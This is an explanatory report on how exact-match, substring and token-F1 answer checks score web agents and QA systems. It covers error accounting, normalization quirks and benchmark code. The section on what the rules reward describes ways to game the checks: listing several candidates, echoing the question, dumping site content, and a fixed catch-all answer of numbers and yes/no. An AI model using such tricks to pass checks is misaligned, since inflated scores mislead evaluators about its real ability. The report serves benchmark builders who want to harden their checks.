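# Exact-match and substring answer checks for web-browsing and question-answering agents

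## What an answer check decides and how its errors are counted

An answer check is a small program that marks an AI system's final answer right or wrong by comparing it with a stored reference answer. Researchers use these checks in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, including question-answering systems and web-browsing agents. Developers also use them in training, where the verdict becomes the reward. The check usually compares text strings. Exact match (EM) requires the whole answer to equal the reference, while a substring check only requires the answer to contain it. Looser checks give credit for shared words or similar meaning. Because all these comparisons only approximate correctness, a check can pass wrong answers and fail right ones.

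### From request to verdict

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of several kinds of website, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting service, and wrote 812 tasks for them. The agent is a language model that operates a browser. It reads the request and the current page, picks an action such as clicking a link or typing into a search box, and repeats this with each new page until it submits an answer. In one task the agent has to name the customer with the most cancellations, so it would have to find the shop's order records and count. The reference answer is "Samantha Jones", and the check is exact match.

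The check evaluates only the agent's final string. An agent that guessed "Samantha Jones" gets the same mark as one that counted every order to reach that answer, and an agent that counted correctly but put the name in a full sentence fails. The reference answer is itself a human judgment, since two annotators worked out each answer separately and a third settled their disagreements.

### Why benchmark builders compare strings

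The obvious alternatives to an answer check are human marking and an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is right. In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) argue that human marking becomes less feasible as tasks get harder and outputs longer, and that a judge model brings biases that are hard to spot and has to be stronger than the model it marks. They instead wrote 466 questions that each have one short factual answer. For one question, the agent must report how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on acne patients, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The agent has to browse to find the record, but marking its answer only requires comparing it with the reference, "90".

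Cost and repeatability still matter to benchmark builders who have good judge models available. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), which shows agents the same websites in designs from different eras of the internet, uses fixed rules for both reasons. A fixed rule will give the same answer the same verdict next year, even if judge models have changed.

The approach has spread well beyond quiz questions. *AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) contains 214 time-consuming tasks for the open web, such as finding a gym with early classes. Some came from people who had needed to do them, and crowdworkers made 102 more using such tasks as templates. The team kept only tasks whose answers were short and unlikely to change soon. They score text by word overlap and numbers by closeness, and also report exact match. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) puts the agent in a conversation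 with a simulated customer. In the paper's sample task, the customer returns a water bottle and wants to know how much money each of two options would save, so the agent's messages must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64".

The check matters even more in training, because the model has no other measure of success to learn from. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained language models to issue search queries while reasoning, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer exactly matched the reference. They didn't use a learned reward model because it would add computation and complexity, and because training at scale is sensitive to the form of the reward. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) used token F1 (a score from 0 to 1 based on the words the answer and reference share) as the outcome reward for a search agent. They then tested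 the agent with F1 and exact match on seven question-answering datasets, including Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different checks. For example, *Surfer 2* (2025) reports a WebArena result based on five GPT-4.1 judges voting on the final output, instead of the benchmark's original string rules.

### Answers and states

Many web tasks produce no answer to compare. If the task is to post a question in WebArena's New York forum, the WebArena program finds the agent's latest post and checks its address for the forum's name and its body for the requested words. This is a state check, which inspects what the agent changed or where it ended up and ignores what the agent reported. State checks and answer checks overlap somewhat, since this program applies the same exact-match and substring functions to the address and the post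 that other tasks apply to the answer.

Benchmarks differ in how much they rely on answer checks and state checks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes AssistantBench as relying on answer matching and WorkArena, a set of office workflows, as relying on database records, while WebArena uses both. τ-bench multiplies the two results, so its reward is 1 only if the final database is exactly as it should be and the agent's messages contain every required string. State checks can also mis-score runs, for instance when a task has several acceptable end states and the builder thought of only one, but this report is about checks on the answer text.

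### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a wrong or unearned answer that the check accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. Both occur in practice, sometimes on the same benchmark. *cotomi Act* (2026), a paper on another web agent, reports that WebArena's automatic scorer made enough errors of each kind that the agent's developers had three annotators verify every verdict by hand.

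These definitions assume that somebody knows which answers are right, which is not always clear. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, hold that an answer that breaks a stated format rule has truly failed, though a person who only wanted the information would probably accept it. Sometimes the instructions and the reference answer conflict. One of GAIA's sample questions calls for commas as thousands separators, yet the printed reference answer is "White; 5876". An agent that follows the instruction and writes "5,876" is marked correct only if normalization, the rewriting of both strings to a common form, removes the comma. An auditor who counts false negatives therefore has to decide how strictly to apply format rules, and two careful auditors may decide differently.

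If a search engine is down or a login page blocks the agent, the agent fails the task and the check correctly marks the failure, but the result is weak evidence of the agent's ability. Dong and colleagues count such broken tasks separately from false negatives.

### How the errors enter the score

Let *s* be the true success rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's answer is really right. Let *a* be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the check passes, and *b* the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it fails. Right answers then contribute *s*(1 − *b*) to the score and wrong ones contribute (1 − *s*)*a*:

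observed score = *s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a*

The relation is an old one. Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to correct estimates of how common a condition is when the screening test makes mistakes, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. It holds for any check with a pass/fail verdict, string rules included. (Token F1 gives partial credit, so it needs a cut-off before the terms apply.)

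If *s* = 40%, *a* = 5% and *b* = 10%, right answers contribute 40% × 90% = 36 points and wrong ones 60% × 5% = 3 points, so the observed score is 39%. On 1,000 tasks, the check fails 40 right answers and passes 30 wrong ones. These 70 wrong verdicts lower the score by only one point because the two kinds of error mostly cancel out.

False positives and false negatives cancel at one success rate, which Lee and colleagues derive. In the notation used here it is *s* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), or one third for the rates above. The check overstates the success rate of agents below this point and understates it for agents above it. With the same *a* and *b*, an agent that is never right scores exactly *a*, one that is right 5% of the time scores about 9%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 81.5%. False positives therefore matter most for weak agents, and false negatives for strong ones.

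These errors don't change the order of agents if *a* and *b* are the same for all of them. True rates of 40% and 60% become 39% and 56%, which narrows the gap from 20 points to 17. But the error rates depend on how an agent writes. Suppose a third agent is right only 30% of the time but lists several candidates in each answer, so that 20% of its wrong answers pass and only 5% of its right ones fail. It scores 42.5%, above the agent whose true rate is 40%. Solving the formula for *s* recovers the true rate from an observed score, but this requires error rates measured on that agent's answers or on answers much like them.

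Wrong verdicts matter more when scores are close. In the GAIA results of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which cover 165 questions, the top two entries scored 64.8% and 64.2%. These scores differ by one question, so a single wrong verdict could produce that gap.

### Share of what?

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it was divided by. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, of which the check passes 300 and fails 700. People review the verdicts and find that all the passes are right but 10% of the fails are wrong.

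| | Check passes | Check fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 300 | 70 | 370 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 630 | 630 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The 10% of FAIL verdicts that are wrong amount to 70 runs. The agent really succeeded in 370 runs, so the check failed 19% of the true successes (70 of 370). This 19% is *b*, which goes in the formula, while the 10% indicates how far to trust a FAIL verdict. The same 70 runs are 7% of all runs, so the score is 30% when the true success rate is 37%.

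The same share of wrong FAIL verdicts can correspond to very different shares of true successes rejected, depending on how often the agent passes. Suppose 10% of FAIL verdicts are wrong and every PASS verdict is correct. If a stronger agent has 800 passes and 200 fails, the check has rejected 20 of its 820 true successes, or 2.4%. If a weak agent has 50 passes and 950 fails, the check has rejected 95 of its 145 true successes, or about two thirds.

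Audits often report only one of these shares because of how they select runs. Dong and colleagues examined 150 runs, all with a FAIL verdict. They could therefore calculate the share of FAIL verdicts that were wrong but, as they note, could not find false positives. Calculating *b* would also require the number of true successes among the runs that passed.

False positives raise the same difficulty. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a customer-service benchmark that uses a state check rather than an answer check, tested whether agents that reached the correct final state had also made the required disclosures and followed the required procedures. Of 840 runs, 466 reached the right state but failed the check on procedure. The paper reports this as 55.5% of all runs and 80.1% of the runs that passed on outcome. The rate that corresponds to *a* is 64%, which is the 466 runs divided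 by the 724 that fell short on outcome, procedure or both.

Overall agreement, another common statistic, can mislead when nearly all runs succeed. Ishmam and Marino found that their rules agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of runs by a strong "teacher" agent using human-refined plans. Only 11 of those 768 runs failed, so a check that passed every run would have agreed with the judge on about 98.6% of them. The 99.87% figure is therefore good evidence that the rules accept right answers but weak evidence that they reject wrong ones.

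Different kinds of evidence reveal different errors. Reading the matching rules shows which errors of either kind are possible, but not how often they happen. Tests with agents that do no work can expose only false positives, and training runs mostly show the false positives that a model learns to produce. People who re-mark recorded runs can find both kinds of error if they review passes as well as fails. Comparing a repaired check with the original can also find both, to the extent that the repaired check is itself right.

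## How the matching rules work

Papers usually name their matching rule but omit the details that determine borderline cases, such as how the rule handles a comma or a trademark sign. Those details are in the code, and they can differ between two checks with the same name.

### Exact match

Many question-answering checks descend from the scoring script of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a 2016 collection of more than 100,000 reading-comprehension questions. The script for version 1.1, which Hugging Face hosts, puts both the answer and the reference through four steps:

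1. Convert all letters to lowercase.
2. Delete punctuation marks.
3. Delete the words "a", "an" and "the".
4. Reduce each run of spaces to a single space and trim the ends.

An answer passes the exact-match check if it is identical to the reference answer after both are normalized. For example, "The Eiffel Tower!" matches "eiffel tower" because both normalize to "eiffel tower".

Step 2 deletes punctuation marks without leaving a space, so "Jean-Paul Sartre" becomes "jeanpaul sartre", which doesn't match "Jean Paul Sartre". It deletes only the 32 ASCII punctuation marks, so curly apostrophes, long dashes and the ™ sign stay in the text. If the reference came from a web page that spells "McDonald’s" with a curly apostrophe, an agent that types a straight one fails, because its answer becomes "mcdonalds" while the reference keeps its apostrophe.

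Step 3 deletes "a" even where the letter is the whole answer. Suppose a question asks for a patient's blood type and the reference is "A". Normalization turns the reference into an empty string, and an agent that submits an empty string then passes. (If the agent submits nothing at all for a question, the script gives it zero.)

SQuAD stores several human answers to a question as references, and the script compares the agent's answer with each of them and keeps the best result. An answer *x* passes if *N*(*x*) = *N*(*r*) for at least one *r* in *R*, where *N* applies the four steps and *R* is the set of references. Adding a reference can therefore turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse. The code of PyTerrier, a current toolkit for retrieval research, applies the same four steps and also keeps the best result.

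### The substring check

Implementations of the substring check differ in how much they normalize the two strings first. The version in Inspect, the model evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, ignores only differences in capitalization by default. Question-answering papers that report cover exact match often apply the SQuAD normalization steps to both strings.

The comparison matches characters and ignores word boundaries. If the reference is "Iran", the answer "Tirana" passes because it contains the letters i-r-a-n. The reference "90" also matches "1990" and "$190". The answer must contain the whole reference, so "Jones" fails if the reference is "Samantha Jones". If the SQuAD steps reduce the reference to an empty string, as they do with blood type A, every answer passes, because every string contains the empty string.

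Inspect also offers a narrower test, which passes an answer only if the reference appears at a set position in it, by default the end. This suits models that write out their reasoning before giving the answer. An option for numbers removes currency symbols and thousands separators before comparing.

When a task stores several strings, the code treats them either as alternatives or as parts of one answer. SQuAD's references are alternatives, so matching one is enough, and an extra reference makes the check easier to pass. The strings in an agent benchmark are more often parts, such as a name and an email address. The answer must then contain all of them, so an extra string makes the check harder to pass.

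Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, list weak string matching among eight recurring flaws of agent benchmarks.

### Token F1

To compute token F1, the SQuAD script normalizes both strings, splits them at the spaces and counts the words they have in common. Call this count *c*, and let the answer have *m* words and the reference *n*. Precision is the share of the answer's words that match, *c*/*m*, and recall is the share of the reference's words that the answer covers, *c*/*n*. F1 is their harmonic mean:

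F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*c* / (*m* + *n*)

The form on the right follows by substitution and is easier to calculate by hand. When there are several reference answers, the script again keeps the highest score.

A repeated word counts only as many times as it appears in both strings, so an answer containing "Quest" three times gets one match against a reference that has it once. Word order has no effect, so "Germany beat Brazil" gets the full score of 1 against "Brazil beat Germany". All words carry the same weight, whether or not they decide the answer. The wrong date "15 April 1912" shares two of three words with the reference "14 April 1912" and scores 0.67.

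The script returns an F1 of 0 if the strings share no words, including when normalization has removed every word. For a question whose answer is blood type A, the correct response "A" therefore passes exact match but gets an F1 of 0.

### WebArena's three functions

WebArena (Zhou et al.) has one function for each degree of strictness, and each task's annotation specifies which function to run and which strings to use.

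`exact_match` is for answers with a standard form, such as a customer's name. Under the paper's definition, an answer scores 1 only if it is identical to the reference. WebArena's own evaluator is slightly more lenient, since it lowercases both strings and trims outer spaces and quotation marks before comparing them. A third-party port of the checks, hosted on GitLink, compares the raw strings, so "samantha jones" does not match "Samantha Jones".

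Descriptions of the benchmark differ on `exact_match`. ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, part of the documentation for a repaired edition of WebArena, describes the original's matching as substring matching plus an LLM judge and doesn't mention exact match. Zhu and colleagues list all three methods and criticize exact match for rejecting alternative wordings. The code supports their account, because `exact_match` tests equality and fails an answer that merely contains the reference. ServiceNow's summary may still fairly describe the rules that most tasks use.

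`must_include` is the substring check, which Zhou and colleagues use where the answer is an unordered list or where only certain key facts matter. One task asks for the name and email address of the customer with a given phone number, and the answer must contain both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", in any order and with any words around them. The evaluator multiplies the results for the separate strings, so one missing string makes the score zero. It also multiplies the results of different kinds of check. OpenJarvis' *webchorearena_scorer*, which documents a scorer that runs WebArena's evaluator on a related set of web chores, describes the final result as the product of separate scores for the answer text, page address and page content.

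A substring check is nearly useless for a reference such as "0", which also occurs in "10" and "2023". If the only required string is a single character, WebArena's evaluator instead splits the answer into words and looks for a word equal to that character. With "0" as the reference, "There are 0 reviews" passes and "There are 10 reviews" fails. Longer references still get the substring check, so "10" matches "2010".

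`fuzzy_match` uses a language model, originally a June 2023 version of GPT-4, to grade the agent's answer. The prompt tells the model to act as a teacher's helper grading a student. It includes the question, the reference, the agent's answer and a note that the student may use different wording. The model grades the answer as correct, incorrect or partially correct, and only "correct" earns a point. The function is meant for answers that people write in many ways. For example, the references for a task that compares walking and driving times are "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min", but an agent might well write "2 hours 58 minutes" or "2:58".

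To test the judge, Zhou and colleagues marked 40 answers by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 39. Because 49 of the 82 answers that need the judge are dates or durations, they also generated 900 examples of each in varied formats, and GPT-4 judged every one correctly. This is good evidence that the judge recognizes equivalent answers in different formats, but weaker evidence that it rejects near misses, because the wrong pairs were sampled at random and a random wrong date is usually far from the right one.

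Zhu and colleagues report a case in which the judge marked a wrong answer correct. The task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Logan airport, and the reference answer is 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53.

`fuzzy_match` also works differently across implementations. The scorer that OpenJarvis documents uses GPT-4o as the judge. The port on GitLink uses a substring test instead, with a comment in the code that a language model should replace it. In that version, an answer checked against "walking: 2h58min" must contain that exact text to pass.

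### Tasks whose right answer is "N/A"

WebArena includes requests that an agent cannot fulfil, such as one for the online shop's contact number, which isn't on the site. The reference answer for these tasks is "N/A", and the agent should respond with that or an equivalent.

Exact matching alone is a poor test for impossible tasks, because an agent may not know that the benchmark expects the string "N/A". Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-4 with and without an instruction to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible. With the instruction, it succeeded on 77.78% of the impossible tasks. Without it, GPT-4 succeeded on 44.44% by explaining in its own words why the task could not be done. To accept such explanations, the check has to recognize a refusal in any wording, so the `fuzzy_match` prompt defines "N/A" for the judge as "not achievable". The evaluator described in OpenJarvis has a separate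 function, `ua_match`, for unachievable tasks. Because the check is loose, the judge also accepts an empty reply on these tasks, as Zhu and colleagues found.

### GAIA's scorer

GAIA limits each answer to a number, a list, or a string of one or a few words, and its scorer, also on Hugging Face, has a branch for each. The reference answer alone determines the branch. If it parses as a number, the scorer treats the agent's answer as a number too. Otherwise, if the reference answer contains a comma or semicolon, the scorer treats both answers as lists. In all other cases, it treats both as strings.

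For numbers, the scorer deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the answer, converts what remains to a number and checks whether it equals the reference. Against the reference "90", the answers "90.0", "$90" and "90%" all pass, while "90 people" and "ninety" fail because they don't convert. The scorer does not allow for rounding. Deleting commas works for "1,000" but turns "1,5", which means 1.5 in many European countries, into 15.

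For lists, the scorer splits both strings at every comma and semicolon and fails the answer if the item counts differ. If the counts match, it compares the items in order, treating each as a number or a string according to the reference. There is no partial credit, and the right items in the wrong order fail. Hazy Research's *test gaia eval*, a set of automated tests for another implementation of GAIA's check, applies the same length rule and requires "a, b" to fail against "a, b, c".

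The splitting resolves the conflict in GAIA's sample question against an agent that follows the instruction. The reference, "White; 5876", contains a semicolon, so the scorer treats it as a list of two items. The agent's answer, "White; 5,876", splits into three items, "White", "5" and "876", and fails on length. The code that would have deleted the comma never runs. The same problem affects any large number stored as a reference with its comma. The scorer would treat "5,876" as a list of two numbers, pass "5; 876" and fail "5876".

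For strings, the scorer deletes all spaces and ASCII punctuation, lowercases the rest and tests for equality. According to comments in the code, it deletes spaces so that "sea gull" matches "seagull", and it keeps punctuation in list items because the comparison may depend on it. A full stop at the end of an answer therefore doesn't affect a string match, but it can turn the last item of a list from "c" into "c." and make an otherwise correct answer fail.

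One line replaces missing answers with the word "None". If a reference answer were "None", an agent that returned nothing would pass.

### Required text in τ-bench

τ-bench's test for required text is a substring check applied to a conversation instead of a final answer, so the agent doesn't have to commit itself at the end. In the task about the returned water bottle, it can mention both amounts along the way, and the check doesn't establish which amount the agent attached to which option.

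The strength of this test depends on the required text. An agent is unlikely to write "54.04" by chance, but Zhu and colleagues mention required text as short as "4", which occurs in any message that gives a departure time of 14:30. If a task lists no required text, the result depends only on the database.

### One reference answer under every rule

ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes* gives "Quest Lumaflex™ Band" as a sample answer to a WebArena task. Suppose it is the reference answer to a question about a shop's best-selling product, and six agents give the answers below. The exact-match column applies to the SQuAD script, WebArena's `exact_match` and GAIA's string branch, which agree on all six answers. The substring column applies to `must_include` and τ-bench's required text. The last column shows the expected `fuzzy_match` verdict if the judge follows its instructions.

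| Answer | Right? | Exact match | Substring | Token F1 | `fuzzy_match` (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quest Lumaflex™ Band | Yes | Pass | Pass | 1.00 | Pass |
| Quest Lumaflex Band | Yes | Fail | Fail | 0.67 | Pass |
| The best seller is the Quest Lumaflex™ Band. | Yes | Fail | Pass | 0.67 | Pass |
| Yoga Mat, Jump Rope, Quest Lumaflex™ Band, Water Bottle, Foam Roller | No, names five products | Fail | Pass | 0.43 | Fail |
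| It is not the Quest Lumaflex™ Band. | No | Fail | Pass | 0.67 | Fail |
| the Lumaflex band made by Quest | Yes | Fail | Fail | 0.50 | Pass |

Exact match accepts neither wrong answer here, but it rejects three of the four right ones. The substring check accepts only one of those three, the full sentence, and it also accepts both wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues recommend that substring checks handle words such as "not", but none of the string rules in the table do.

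F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the answer and the reference, counted after normalization. The reference has three words: "quest", "lumaflex™" and "band". The answer without the trademark sign also has three words and shares two with the reference, so it scores 4/6. Normalization removes both occurrences of "the" from the full sentence, leaving six words, three of them shared, for a score of 6/9. The denial also has six words and shares the same three, so it gets the same score as the sentence it contradicts. The list has eleven words, including the same three, and scores 6/14.

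No cut-off would turn these scores into correct verdicts. One low enough to pass the paraphrase, at 0.50, also passes the denial, at 0.67.

The expected verdicts of `fuzzy_match` are all correct, but they depend on the judge. The list is the hardest case. It scores zero if the judge calls it "partially correct", but a more lenient judge might accept it because it includes the right product.

Adding a second reference, "Quest Lumaflex Band", would slightly improve the string rules' results. The answer without the sign would pass both exact match and the substring check and get an F1 of 1, and the paraphrase's F1 would rise from 0.50 to 0.75. The list and the denial would still pass the substring check.

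### Normalization as a choice of what counts as the same

Normalization sorts strings into groups, where two strings share a group if they become identical after normalization. Exact match passes an answer if it is in the same group as a reference answer, so the choice of normalization steps determines which strings count as matching.

Adding a step at the end of the process can only turn fails into passes, because strings that are already identical stay identical after further processing. Some of the new passes are right answers that the check used to reject, and others are different answers that the added step makes identical to the reference answer.

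GAIA's deletion of spaces does both. It removes the false negative for which its authors added it, "sea gull" against "seagull". It also makes "1 12th Street" and "112th Street" the same address, since both become "112thstreet". SQuAD keeps the spaces and has other collisions instead:

| Two strings | Same answer? | SQuAD script | GAIA scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| sea gull / seagull | Yes | Different | Same |
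| The Beatles / Beatles | Yes | Same | Different |
| Lumaflex™ / Lumaflex | Yes | Different | Different |
| 1 12th Street / 112th Street | No | Different | Same |
| hepatitis A / hepatitis | No | Same | Different |
| 1.5 / 15 | No | Same | Different |

Each scorer wrongly treats two of the first three pairs as different. SQuAD's scorer deletes articles, so "Beatles" matches "The Beatles", but "hepatitis A" also loses its "A". It deletes punctuation too, which turns 1.5 into 15. GAIA's scorer avoids confusing those two numbers only because it parses the reference as a number. In a longer string, it also deletes the decimal point, so "version 1.5" matches "version 15".

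The order of the steps also matters. If a developer put GAIA's deletion of spaces at the start of the SQuAD script, "The Beatles" would become "thebeatles" before the script looked for articles. The script would then fail to remove "the", so "The Beatles" would no longer match "Beatles". Deleting spaces at the end would avoid this false negative.

It can be hard to fix one false negative without causing other errors, as the trademark sign shows. Many programs clean text with a compatibility normalization defined by Unicode, the character-encoding standard. It converts ™ into the letters "TM", so "lumaflex™" becomes "lumaflextm" and still doesn't match "lumaflex". Deleting every non-ASCII character would fix this match, but it would also reduce the names of Beijing and Shanghai, written in Chinese characters, to the same empty string. Deleting only ™, ® and © is safer, but someone has to add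 that rule before an agent omits one of the symbols.

No single set of steps suits every kind of answer. For example, a rule that removes the period at the end of a name could also remove the decimal point from a price. *WebArena Verified*, the repaired edition of WebArena that ServiceNow documents, therefore uses type-aware comparison, which parses an answer as a date, an amount or a name before comparing it.

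## What the rules reward, worked out from their definitions

An agent that has narrowed a question down to two answers can submit the likelier one or submit both. The matching rule determines which choice scores higher, so we can work this out from the rule's definition without running an agent. We can also find other wrong answers that pass and right answers that fail. This works for every string rule but not for `fuzzy_match`, whose result depends on the language model it uses.

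### Listing several candidates

Suppose exactly one of the agent's candidates is right, the most likely with probability *p*₁, the second most likely with probability *p*₂, and so on. Assume also that all candidates have the same number of words, that no two share a word, and that only commas separate them. SQuAD's normalization deletes commas, so they don't affect token F1.

An answer that lists several candidates passes a substring check if the correct one is among them. Its chance of passing is the sum of the candidates' probabilities of being correct, so adding another candidate can raise that chance but never lower it.

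Under exact match, an answer that lists two or more guesses scores zero, so the agent does best by submitting only its top guess. The same is true under GAIA's scorer. If the reference is a single string or number, the scorer joins the guesses together, so they don't match. If the reference is a list with fewer items, it marks the answer wrong because the lengths differ.

Token F1 falls between the two. If each candidate has *n* words and the agent lists *m* of them, the answer has *mn* words and the reference has *n*. When the right candidate is on the list, the two share *n* words:

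F1 = 2*n* / (*mn* + *n*) = 2 / (*m* + 1)

An answer that lists two candidates scores 2/3 if either is right, so its expected score is 2(*p*₁ + *p*₂)/3. This is more than *p*₁, the expected score of the best guess alone, whenever *p*₂ is more than half of *p*₁.

The table shows the results for four candidates with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

| Candidates listed | Chance of passing substring check | Chance of passing exact match | Expected token F1 |
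|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 40% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Top two | 70% | 0% | 0.47 |
| Top three | 90% | 0% | 0.45 |
| All four | 100% | 0% | 0.40 |

F1 peaks at two candidates. In general, if the *m* candidates already listed have a total probability of *P*, adding the next one raises expected F1 if its probability exceeds *P*/(*m* + 1), half the current expected score. Here the top two score 0.467, so the third candidate would need a probability above 23.3%, but it has only 20%. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derived a matching result for programs that label documents. If the program's probabilities are accurate, it maximizes F1 by applying every label whose probability exceeds half the best achievable F1.

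The incentive to list every candidate is strongest for an agent that has no idea which one is correct. With *k* equally likely candidates, one guess has an expected F1 of 1/*k*, while listing them all scores 2/(*k* + 1) for certain. With ten candidates, guessing scores 0.10 on average and listing them all scores 0.18. The advantage approaches a factor of two as *k* grows. Lipton and colleagues found that a program whose probabilities carry no information likewise maximizes F1 by applying every label to every document.

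These results depend on how the answer is worded. If the agent joins two one-word candidates with "or", the answer has three words and scores only 0.50 when one of them is right, so listing both never beats giving the best guess alone. With two-word names and an "or", listing both scores better on average only if *p*₂ is more than three quarters of *p*₁. Shared words also reduce the gain, because a wrong guess then earns partial credit. An agent that considers "14 April 1912" and "15 April 1912" equally likely expects 0.83 from giving one date and gets 0.86 from "14 15 April 1912".

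A cut-off that turns F1 into pass or fail can make listing several candidates more attractive. If answers pass at 0.50 or above, a list of three candidates passes whenever one of them is right, just as it would under a substring check. Adding a fourth candidate would lower the score to 0.40, and the answer would fail.

A human judge can accept a wordy answer but reject a list of possible answers. *Assessor Instructions*, written for judges in the TREC evaluations run by NIST, the US standards institute, tells them to accept an answer surrounded by other text, but probably to reject it if that text interferes with recognizing the answer. A substring check accepts both, because it only tests whether the correct answer appears. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask benchmark builders to make sure that an agent can't pass by systematically listing all possible answers. They judged that neither WebArena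 nor τ-bench met this requirement.

The agent can produce the candidates without reasoning about the question. As Zhu and colleagues note, it could enumerate the content of a website, which makes every string on it a candidate. If a task requires a customer's name and email address, a dump of the whole customer table contains both, so the agent wouldn't need to match them up. Wang and colleagues describe a single fixed answer for all tasks, consisting of the numbers from 0 to 999 followed by "yes", "no", "true", "false" and "n/a". WebArena's special treatment of single-character references doesn't stop this answer, because each digit appears in the list as a separate word.

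### Questions that contain their own answer

Some questions name the candidate answers. *Combining Lexical and Dense Retrieval for Computationally Efficient Multi-hop Question Answering* (2021) quotes a typical case from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two Wikipedia pages: "Which has smaller flowers, Campsis or Kalmiopsis?" An agent that repeats this question passes a substring check, whichever plant is right. This is query echo, and it doesn't require intent to cheat, since an agent that honestly reports "I couldn't determine whether Campsis or Kalmiopsis has smaller flowers" also passes.

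Exact match fails both of these responses. Token F1 gives the repeated question a score of 2/8, or 0.25, because one of its seven words matches the one-word reference. If the agent cuts the question down to the two plant names, the score rises to 0.67, which is higher than the expected score of 0.50 for picking one plant at random.

Yes/no questions are less vulnerable to an agent that repeats the question. *Performance Prediction for Multi-hop Questions* (2023) gives another HotpotQA question, which asks whether Stanley Kubrick and Elio Petri were from different countries. The reference is "yes", which doesn't occur in the question, so repeating the question fails the substring check. But if a developer adds "Answer yes or no" to the prompt, an agent that repeats the whole prompt passes the check whether the reference is "yes" or "no".

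Requests to web agents can have the same form. For example, an online shop's manager might ask whether Samantha Jones or Sean Miller has cancelled more orders. No one seems to have published a count of web-agent tasks that contain their own reference answer.

The nearest figures come from question-answering datasets. According to *HopWeaver* (2025), comparison questions make up 30.1% of 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has about 193,000 questions. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) describes these questions as naming both things they compare. The share of questions open to query echo could be lower than 30.1%, because some comparisons have a yes/no answer, or higher, because other kinds of question can also contain their answers, although many do not. For example, one HotpotQA question asks what government position was held by the woman who portrayed Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*,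 and names neither the woman nor the position.

A model can also benefit from names in the question without repeating the whole question. *E-BERT* (2019) examines LAMA, a test of factual knowledge in which the answer is sometimes part of the subject's name. (A constructed example is asking which company makes the Toyota Corolla.) BERT, an early language model, scored about 8% lower on a filtered version without such easy questions, while a variant called E-BERT-replace scored less than 1% lower. The paper takes this as a sign that BERT had partly relied on helpful names. Exact match doesn't prevent this, because it checks only the answer, which is correct.

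Benchmark builders can prevent query echo by restricting what counts as an answer. In *TyDi QA-WANA* (2025), a benchmark for languages of West Asia and North Africa, a model answers "yes", "no" or "null", or marks text in the article. The three fixed answers score 1 or 0, and F1 applies only to marked text. A model therefore earns no partial credit for repeating the question.

### Denials

A substring check passes an answer that denies the reference, such as "It is not the Quest Lumaflex™ Band", and matching whole words doesn't prevent this. *Not One Belief* (2026) scores several language models' answers with a containment check that compares whole words. Its example is the answer "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the reference is Edward Hopper. This weakness mattered most for Mistral's long answers, so the researchers had an LLM read those in full. They screened the other models'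 answers with a search pattern for negation.

Failing every answer that contains "not" would create new errors. "Edward Hopper, not Norman Rockwell" is right but has the same words as the wrong answer. Token F1 gives both 0.57, and exact match fails both. To tell them apart, a check has to determine which name the "not" applies to.

### Short references

A shorter reference is more likely to appear in a long answer by accident. One required text in τ-bench, for example, is "4". If flights leave at random minutes of the day, about 31% of 24-hour departure times contain a 4. A message that lists five such times has about an 85% chance of containing a 4, whatever the customer asked. A random price between 10.00 and 99.99 has only a 1 in 9,000 chance of being "54.04".

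The reference "no" is just as weak. It occurs inside "know", "not" and "another", so an agent that answers "I do not know" passes. Whole-word matching fixes this case and most accidental matches inside longer numbers, but "I have no idea" still passes. Wang and colleagues advise builders to require exact or nearly exact matches for short answers and not to use substring matching on them. They also recommend testing the normalization on pairs of strings that should not match.

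Some checks also apply the reverse rule, accepting an answer if the reference contains it. "Miller" then passes against "Sean Miller", which may be reasonable, but "New" also passes against "New York". *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) measured the effect by removing the reverse rule and rescoring a small Llama model's answers to 35,821 questions. For the original model, 457 answers had passed only because of this rule, and removing it lowered average accuracy from 37.68% to 36.20%. A version trained with the paper's own method had only 132 such answers, and its accuracy fell from 45.98% to 45.67%. The reverse rule therefore narrowed the gap between the two models from 9.5 points to 8.3. These counts include any correct short forms, so they are upper limits on the false positives the rule caused.

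### Empty and "N/A" references

If a check requires every string on a list and the list is empty, ordinary programming logic makes the result true because no string is missing, so every answer passes. Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI systems, documents a keyword check that returns false for an empty list to stop "all of nothing" from passing. Neither default suits a task that requires no text, because each gives every answer the same result.

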